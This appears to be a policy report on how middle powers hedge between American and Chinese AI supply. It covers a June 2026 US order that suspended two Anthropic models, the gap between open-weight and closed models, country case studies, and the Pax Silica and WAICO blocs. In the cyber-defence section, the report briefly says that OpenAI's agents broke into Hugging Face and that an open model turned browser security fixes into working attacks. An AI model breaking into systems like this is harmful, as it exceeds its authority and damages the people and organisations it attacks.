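None of these counts covers access to the models themselves, which the United States cut off for a time in June 2026. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a government directive on 12 June about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the department had sent the directive.

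CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Padmanabhan's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026).

The government cited national security. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. If that was the reason, a ban by nationality was an odd remedy, because an American could have used the same jailbreak.

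It is unclear how long the suspension lasted. Brookings wrote on 8 September that it had continued until the government lifted the controls, but gave no date.

No public account seems to name a foreign government or company that lost an important service, or to estimate the cost. The harm was probably limited, because customers had little time to build on such new models and could switch to an older Anthropic model or one from another American developer. The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off a model within hours, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a longer or wider cut-off would do.

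It also shows that some common precautions would not have helped. The ban applied to people wherever they were, so a data centre on a country's own soil would not have protected its citizens. The ban also made no exception for allies. A second American supplier would have been enough this time, but only because the directive named two models from one company.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says developers and their customers need to consider whether to check users' nationality. Such checks would let American customers keep access during a future ban. They might also make such a ban more likely, since the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans.

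### Who uses open-weight models

An open-weight model that a country had already downloaded would have kept working throughout the suspension. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot scores 151.6. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scores 140.8.

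It is much harder to find out who uses these models, and reliable figures by country are scarce. The attention a model gets is a poor guide to how much it is used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim, probably with some exaggeration, that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a sensation in January 2025. But they think two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

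People often use download counts to compare the spread of American and Chinese models, but these counts have several gaps:

- An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once may serve a million customers.
- Many people use open-weight models through a cloud service and never download them.
- A download from a server in Singapore may serve users in Indonesia or Australia.
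- Developers often adapt a model and publish it under a new name. Downloads of the new version may not count towards the original, which can hide its Chinese or American origin.

Even a perfect count would measure popularity better than dependence. A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model depends on China for new versions, but the Chinese government can't turn off the copy the ministry already has.

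### What falling back would cost

A country that lost all the closed American models and had to use the best open-weight one would fall back about four months, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so four months of progress is about 5 points.

That estimate is too low. Epoch AI measured the difference in scores directly and found an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Falling back would therefore be like going from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) to its GPT-5 (August 2025).

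The two results differ because Epoch AI used a lenient test to measure the lag. Scores on the index are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they instead required the open model's actual index score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. At 14 points a year, six months is equivalent to 7 points, close to the measured gap.

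The real gap may be larger than 8 points. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and that leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

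A customer who lost Fable 5 could have switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared the two models on 17 June, five days after the directive, using a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

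How much these points matter depends on the work. A hospital that uses AI to summarise letters might hardly notice the change, but an engineering company whose AI agents work unsupervised for hours might have to bring people back.

### Why cyber defence could lose more

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this type.

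Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones, which they trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind.

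The lag also matters more in cyber defence than in most other work. A slightly worse translation is still useful, but a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker does. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A country that has only open-weight models loses that head start, because criminals can download the same ones. It would be at an even greater disadvantage against a state that had kept its access to closed models.

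Attackers can already do a lot with open-weight models. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. An open-weight fallback is therefore much better than nothing, though one case can't show how often it would be good enough.

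### The chips an open model needs

Downloading an open-weight model may cost nothing, but running it takes a lot of hardware. Some of the largest models have a trillion parameters, which fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 13 of them, and a national health service would need many copies to serve all its hospitals at once.

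Renting the chips can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But a country that rents them will probably depend on an American or Chinese cloud company again.

A country that owns its American chips is safer because they would keep working if Washington blocked new sales. But the country could not then buy more American chips to replace those that fail or to meet growing demand. Chinese chips would avoid that risk but would make the country depend on Beijing for replacements.

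## Country cases: how middle powers have hedged, aligned or pooled

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has had to choose between American and Chinese AI suppliers more openly than most governments. India, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and the European Union have faced milder pressure. All six rely on Nvidia's chips, but they have had different things to offer in return, from memory chips to help in a war.

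### The United Arab Emirates: giving up Huawei for Nvidia

In late 2023 the United States tightened its export controls, which effectively stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to the UAE. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*, Washington feared that the chips would reach China, because the UAE had close technology ties with Chinese companies. Flagship projects stalled, and Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few or no conditions.

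G42, the UAE's main AI company, aligned with the United States. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on its links with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting such ties (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). It then agreed with the US government to divest from China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China*. Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat for its US$1.5 billion investment. Microsoft (2024) describes a binding agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that covers security and compliance with US trade law.

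The Emirati government continued to hedge even though its flagship company had aligned. When a reporter asked whether the UAE would divest from more Chinese technology, its AI minister replied that "government-to-government the UAE is a neutral country", according to TRT World's *UAE, US to seal more deals in artificial intelligence*.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a technology framework and announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest planned outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42's reward for leaving its Chinese partners came that November, about two years after it had begun to do so, when Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the company.

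The Commerce Department went much further in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It took the UAE off two lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical weapons and missiles, and put it in a group of close American partners. Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and certain American companies with operations in the UAE can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence, but all other buyers there still need one.

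G42 had cut ties with China long before, so that can't explain the timing. In 2026 the UAE fought beside the United States against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Its officials then went to the White House to ask for better access to chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In the rule, the Commerce Department cites the UAE's part in the war and its investments in the United States, which the department values at over $1 trillion. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who controls G42, and others had also agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

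Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, got the same approval for 35,000 chips as the UAE's G42 in November 2025, but it still has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), says the two countries don't clearly differ in their links with China. She points instead to the UAE's closer defence ties and to the American export officer who works with Emirati authorities. G42 probably got into the negotiation by leaving Huawei, and military cooperation probably won it the better terms, though two countries are too few to be sure.

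The UAE may have to give up more. If G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their exemption. The rule doesn't define the phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will own most of G42, the Hindustan Times reports, and the company has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties. A sale might secure the chips, but the UAE could lose control of the company that was meant to make it an AI power in its own right.

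American suppliers now provide most of the UAE's AI stack. Nvidia supplies the chips, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle supply much of the software that runs on them. OpenAI has also signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). But the UAE also has its own models, such as the Falcon series.

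Gulf states have kept some ties to China. Chinese-built networks and data centres still operate in the region, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), and two of Abu Dhabi's state funds still invest in China. The Chinese robotics company LinkerBot is looking for Emirati partners, according to Essaid's *Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape* (2026). Beijing could restrict such deals as well. Draft rules described in Cabral's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) would give it more oversight of technology transfers and licensing abroad.

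The July rule has not secured the UAE's chip supply. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that leading members of both American parties pressed Congress to tighten chip controls in November 2026. Most of the campus also has not been built. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the total, in 2026. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand.

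The war that improved the UAE's access to chips also damaged its data centres. Attacks in March hit two Amazon sites, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. A Chinese supplier in the same city would not have protected against that loss. Some Emiratis are interested in "digital embassies", which are servers abroad that stay under the owner's law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, but no Gulf state has one yet.

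### India: several partners and few Chinese suppliers

India has not had to make G42's choice, partly because it had already cut many Chinese ties for its own reasons. After a deadly border clash in 2020, it banned TikTok and, later, hundreds of other Chinese apps. It now deals with Chinese AI mostly at the model layer. In January 2025 the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, which would keep the data in the country and prevent Beijing from cutting off access.

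India buys its chips and much of its cloud computing from American companies. In late 2025 Google promised to invest $15 billion in an Indian AI centre, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI. The government has its own programme, worth $1.25 billion according to Chatham House, which supports Indian models and tries to spread access beyond the major cities. It also subsidises AI chip rental for start-ups and researchers, though the hardware behind India's sovereign AI is still mainly American.

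India keeps diplomatic ties with all sides. In February 2026 it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi and joined Pax Silica during the event. That year it also chaired BRICS, whose members include China and Russia. This looks like hedging, though a country can easily belong to several groups until one of them demands exclusivity.

The United States has shown that it will punish India for its ties with other countries. In August 2025 it raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50%, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. It lowered the tariff in February 2026 under a deal in which, according to Trump, India would stop buying that oil. The dispute was not about AI, but it is an example of the kind of penalty that can cancel the benefit of keeping a second supplier.

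India has also gained from being useful in defence. The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and later eased its access to sensitive technology. Emirati officials cited this precedent when they asked for the same treatment.

### Singapore: free to choose models, less free to buy chips

Singapore's national AI programme builds SEA-LION, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages. It has based different versions on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If one of these developers stopped releasing models, the programme could switch to another's. This form of hedging is inexpensive because Singapore does not pay any of the developers for permission to continue.

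Singapore depends much more on American companies for cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large data centres there, and Amazon helps local businesses adopt AI. Chatham House says Singapore concentrates on training people and on specialised uses in finance and urban planning, where a small country can do well without owning the whole AI stack.

Singapore's position as a trading hub has caused it trouble with Washington. In early 2025 American officials investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through companies in Singapore. That February, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia and may have contained such chips. Despite the prosecution and Singapore's signing of the Pax Silica declaration, the licence requirement in the American chip rule of November 2026 still applied to it.

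The rule's exception for American companies may make it easier for Amazon than for a Singaporean cloud company to expand in Singapore, but the rule does not stop Singapore from downloading Qwen.

### South Korea: memory chips and a contest for sovereign models

South Korea's main AI tie with China is selling it chips. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that more than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and that Korean companies account for over 60% of the world's memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large factories in China that need American equipment.

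The American controls of October 2022 threatened to cut the factories off from equipment. Seoul negotiated exemptions, which let both companies keep bringing it in without a licence for each shipment. News reports in 2023 called the exemptions indefinite, but Washington withdrew them at the end of 2025 and replaced them with permission that the companies must request every year. The exemptions had given South Korea three years to adjust. The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory had already blocked some of the companies' most valuable sales to China.

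The South Korean government is funding domestic models through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, which supports several groups of Korean companies and drops the weaker ones at each review. In January 2026 it dropped a team led by Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because the team's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. This is a strict standard of sovereignty, which SEA-LION would also fail because it is openly built on foreign models.

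The contest has produced results. Brookings, citing the science ministry, reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Brookings also says that Korean models don't match the best American and Chinese ones. A place on the list is evidence of technical skill, but little evidence of how many people or companies use a model.

The models also need American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 of them to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung and Naver. Nvidia needs Korean memory, so a long break in trade would hurt both sides. South Korea is therefore better protected than a country that only buys chips. But the American government decides on exports, and it may accept losses that Nvidia would not.

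### Japan: Noetra and the factory floor

Noetra, Japan's largest recent attempt at sovereign AI, is developing models for robots, factories, hospitals and energy systems rather than a national chatbot. The models are meant to work with images and other data as well as text. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a government agency, selected Noetra, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, including MUFG Bank. Industrial participants include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda.

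The project's main asset is data from Japanese machines. Competing companies are reluctant to share this data, so Brookings suggests *federated training*. Each factory keeps its data on site, trains a copy of the shared model on it, and sends back only the changes to the model, which the project combines. These changes can still reveal something about the data, so the companies would need further safeguards.

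Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the United States could block its expansion. Brookings proposes that middle powers stockpile chips together, design their own for running industrial models, and support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus, but accepts that none of this would close the gap at the frontier. China is also a strong competitor in the field Japan has chosen. It has about two million working industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, and presumably collects a great deal of data from them. So far Noetra has investors and plans, but no product in wide use.

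Japan had aligned with Washington on chips well before Noetra. In 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, which limited its companies' sales to China. Alignment has left it exposed to pressure from Beijing. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces, and in January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. Alignment also did not protect Japanese users from the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

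### The European Union: a common programme that members argue over

The European Union is the only one of the six in which states pool money across borders. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, which was to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. The European Commission opened the tender for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites, about half from the EU and half from national governments, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings reads this as a smaller public commitment than the original.

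EU members disagree about where the computers should go, who should pay, whose data to share and which national company should lead. Such disputes are hard to avoid because each site brings jobs to one country while taxpayers in all of them contribute. They also disagreed about Pax Silica, which the EU joined only in late June 2026, after France initially opposed it.

The gigafactories will not reduce dependence on American chips. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of these chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. That is more than the value of the whole gigafactory programme, which is €30 billion, or about $35 billion at the exchange rate Brookings uses. The statement was part of a trade deal that limited most American tariffs on European goods to 15%, so the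 EU offered to buy chips partly to protect its exports.

Smaller pooled projects already work. The EU and its members jointly fund supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. These machines serve scientists and start-ups, but they are research facilities and don't offer companies a general alternative to Amazon or Microsoft. Mistral, the French developer, comes closer because it now sells computing as well as models. Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

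Both great powers can also divide the EU by pressing individual members. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given ten members almost unrestricted access to American chips while capping sales to the other seventeen. In October 2025 China stopped exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Although the Netherlands had acted alone, carmakers in several European countries began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its control order the following month.

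### Whether "swing states" have influence

Tran gives a more hopeful account of South Korea, Singapore and India, calling them *technological swing states*. These states have real technical ability and can deal with both powers, but they can't impose rules on others. Tran argues that they gain influence because advanced AI is hard to inspect. Even a model's developers can't fully explain its answers, so outsiders have to rely on certificates, audits and disclosure rules. Washington and Beijing don't trust each other's checks, so a capable third country has a chance to do the checking or to translate between the two systems.

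Tran describes three ways of using this position:

- *Delay and hedging*, as in South Korea, means putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse and keeping ties with both powers in the meantime.
- *Selective alignment*, as in Singapore, means working with different partners on different tasks without joining either side overall.
- *Normative intermediation*, as in India, means proposing ideas and wording that countries with different rules can all accept.

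The best evidence of influence comes from South Korea. Washington's exemptions for South Korean factories in China were a concession worth a lot of money. Tran argues that the United States had to weigh the risk of pushing Seoul towards Beijing. A simpler explanation is that American companies needed Korean memory and would have paid more for it if the factories had closed. Either way, South Korea's leverage came from making chips and had little to do with the difficulty of inspecting AI models. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under the AI Diffusion Rule as a gain, but that status never took effect.

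Tran says industry groups have adopted Singapore's voluntary framework for AI governance, citing Singapore's own regulator. The 2024 guide to AI governance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations is stronger evidence of Singapore's influence on its neighbours, because it follows the framework closely. However, the guide is voluntary, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to change anything because of it.

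The claim about India is weaker. Tran argues that India used its 2023 G20 presidency to bring development and inclusion into global AI talks, and that the language then spread. But the G20's 2019 AI principles already began with inclusive growth and sustainable development. India may have given these ideas more prominence, but the paper doesn't compare drafts and final texts from before and after its presidency, which could test this.

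None of the three cases includes an example of the United States or China accepting a swing state's certificate as proof about the other's AI. The paper's central idea is plausible but untested, and most of its evidence is that the states hosted summits, published frameworks and signed partnerships. Tran acknowledges some of these limits, presenting the paper as a first exploration without a full causal theory and not claiming that the three governments planned these strategies. The paper also does not compare the three governments with a similar state that tried to act as a broker and failed.

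### The six cases compared

| | Main American supplies | Main Chinese ties | What it gave up | What it gained | When a great power objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips, cloud, models | Older networks, investments | G42's Chinese partners | Licence-free chips, for now | It cut the ties, and may lose control of G42 |
| India | Chips, cloud | Open-weight models | Little that concerned AI | Large American investments | It accepted a deal to end a tariff penalty over oil |
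| Singapore | Chips, cloud, models | Open-weight models | Little at the model layer | A cheap choice of models | It prosecuted suspected fraud, and still faces licences |
| South Korea | Chips, chipmaking equipment | Customers and factories | Some sales of advanced memory | Three years of exemptions, its own models | Washington cut the exemptions to a year at a time |
| Japan | Chips, cloud | Customers, materials | Some equipment sales | An ally's access to chips | China restricted dual-use exports |
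| European Union | Chips, cloud, models | Electronic parts, open-weight models | A promise to buy $40 billion of chips | Lower tariffs | The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order |

Money and energy made the UAE an attractive partner, but its largest gain came after it helped the United States in a war. India also benefited from defence ties. South Korea gained time because of its memory chips, and among assets in the AI stack, memory has the clearest record of changing an American decision. Japan's and Europe's chipmaking machines should be at least as valuable, but neither has openly used them to bargain, and both have accepted American limits on selling them. Singapore's reputation as a neutral host brought scientists from both sides together, but it did not exempt the country from a licence requirement.

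Pressure from the United States and China has limited middle powers' hedging mostly in chips. The United States pushed G42 to drop Huawei, restricted what Korean factories in China can receive, and persuaded Japan to limit its sales. China has applied pressure through materials and simple chips. Neither has done much to stop middle powers from using the other's open-weight models. They would be less free to do so if China's draft export rules covered model releases, or if the United States sold chips only to buyers that avoid Chinese models.

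Pooling has so far produced shared supercomputers that researchers use, but nothing across borders that large numbers of businesses or public services depend on. Noetra pools the resources of companies within one country and has not yet delivered a product. The gigafactories are still at the tender stage, which Brussels opened only in July 2026. So it is too early to call either a failure, but neither yet shows that pooling can replace an American supplier.

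These six are also atypical because they are large, rich or unusually well connected, and most had something Washington wanted before AI became important. Malaysia, Brazil or Kenya might get much less from the same strategy. Governments announce the deals they win and rarely publicise the requests a great power refused, so bargaining probably looks more successful than it is. All six changed their policies while trade disputes, wars and new chips were changing their options, so nobody can say with confidence what they would have got by choosing differently.

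## Rival blocs, UN votes and military AI summits

The six governments dealt with Washington and Beijing mostly one at a time. Since December 2025 a government has also been able to join Pax Silica on the American side or, from July 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the Chinese side. Neither group includes both rivals, so neither can host cooperation between them. The United Nations and a series of summits on military AI are open to both.

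### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025. They agreed to strengthen critical supply chains and coordinate on economic security, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports the State Department's claim that countries had never before organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets.

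The group grew at a summit in Washington in late June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August and Brookings counted 24 in September, perhaps because only one total includes the United States.

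The initiative is not legally binding. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site that relayed a Reuters report, it aims to promote joint projects and export controls and, over time, to reduce dependence on rival countries for minerals, chips and models. In return, members can take part in shared investments. The initiative also aims "to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that the initiative had not yet attached any licensing requirements to this access. Singapore is a founding member but is still subject to American chip licensing.

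In June the State Department also got 35 governments to sign a separate *AI Opportunity Statement*. According to MLex, they committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* also mentions support for start-ups, research and private investment. A government that takes the statement seriously would find it awkward to propose strict limits on frontier models, so the American bloc could affect safety policy as well as trade.

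### What WAICO asks and offers

WAICO is a more formal body, because its members sign a treaty. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The list published by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) includes middle powers such as Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November there were 38 signatories.

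*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. Their populations add up to about 40% of the world's, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

A council of members takes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Any state may join. SESEC lists three priorities: building AI skills in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. WAICO is independent of the UN, but Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier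 Chinese initiative.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Political declaration | Treaty organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai |
| Members at launch | 7 | 29 |
| Members in autumn 2026 | 24 or 25 | 38 signatories |
| Middle powers include | Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa |
| What members undertake | To secure supply chains and coordinate on economic security | To cooperate on skills, technology and governance |
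| What they are offered | Joint investments and American technology | Training, shared technology and open-source projects |

The most concrete Chinese offer so far is 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, described in CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). WAICO's work on standards could matter more in the long run. Its stated functions include aligning technical standards and making systems work together, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). If dozens of countries write Chinese specifications into their tenders, American suppliers will have to meet them or lose the sales. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will allow real variety in standards or lead its members to adopt Chinese ones.

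WAICO was still getting started in November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, and the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reports that the Russian government accepted it about a week later. The number of signatories therefore overstates how many governments have completed their own approval. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, writes that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

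### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found in late October that Kazakhstan was still the only one of 25 Pax Silica signatories in WAICO.

Kazakhstan gets different things from the two memberships. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) explains that the country has large potential reserves of critical minerals and wants foreign capital and technology to process them, which is close to the core purpose of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan hoped that joining WAICO would bring shared expertise and narrow the technology gap, according to a government document that the legal news site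 Zakon.kz (2026) summarised before the signing.

Chinese companies are already deeply involved in Kazakhstan. During President Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Some involve Huawei, and one concerns a data centre complex of up to 1 gigawatt. Companies often spend less than they announce, but even a fraction of this sum would give Kazakhstan a strong reason to keep its Chinese partners.

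### The draft letter and what followed

The State Department's draft letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August, would bar Pax Silica members from conflicting "duplicative initiatives". It is addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter urges governments to "choose deliberately" and warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", as quoted in Business Today's *Can’t have both*. An unnamed American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

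The draft is undated, the department declined to comment, and its plans for sending the letter are unclear. The draft's rule applies only to signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration. At least ten of the 35 addressees had not signed, so for them the letter would serve as a warning about what joining means.

Kazakhstan and neighbouring Uzbekistan acted before knowing whether a letter would arrive. Four days after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO but wants American technology too. On 24 August, Uzbek presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev praised American chips and models as cutting-edge and Chinese open-source models as much cheaper, and said "we would like to have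 access to both."

The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence, as of 10 September, that Kazakhstan had been told to choose a side. Tokayev had already told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of geopolitical confrontation. In October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio met Kazakhstan's foreign minister and reaffirmed American interest in digital infrastructure, energy and natural resources. Qazinform's summary of the meeting in *Foreign media on Kazakhstan* does not mention WAICO, though Rubio may have raised it in private.

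Kazakhstan has therefore kept both memberships for several months without visible consequences. Its case shows that a country can hold both while the United States only hints at a penalty, but not what would happen if the United States imposed one. The United States also has a reason to hesitate, since Pax Silica would lose a potential source of minerals if Kazakhstan were expelled. It might be less patient with a country that has less to sell.

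China does not seem to have made a comparable demand. In October it even invited the European Union, a Pax Silica member, to join WAICO, according to the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, as relayed by the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az (2026). If the EU accepted, Washington would have to decide whether to apply its draft rule to a partner it would find very hard to exclude. Beijing gives up little by being open, because WAICO gains from every new member and its founders include no other country with a leading position in chips. China could still apply pressure through technology. The Times of Central Asia also reports that Beijing is considering limiting foreign access to some of its leading models, which it could then withhold from countries that displease it.

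Bloc membership also explains poorly which countries the United States restricts. Its November chip rule singles out five countries. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, but Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and Thailand is not among WAICO's first 37 members. Concern about Chinese companies using data centres abroad explains the list better.

### AI at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. The US resolution, adopted on 21 March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in support of development. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, called for helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and its more than 140 co-sponsors included the United States. Both resolutions exclude military uses.

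When the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, no state has objected strongly enough to demand one, though some may have disliked parts of the text. Resolutions of this kind are also not binding, so each power could support the other's resolution without changing its own policies.

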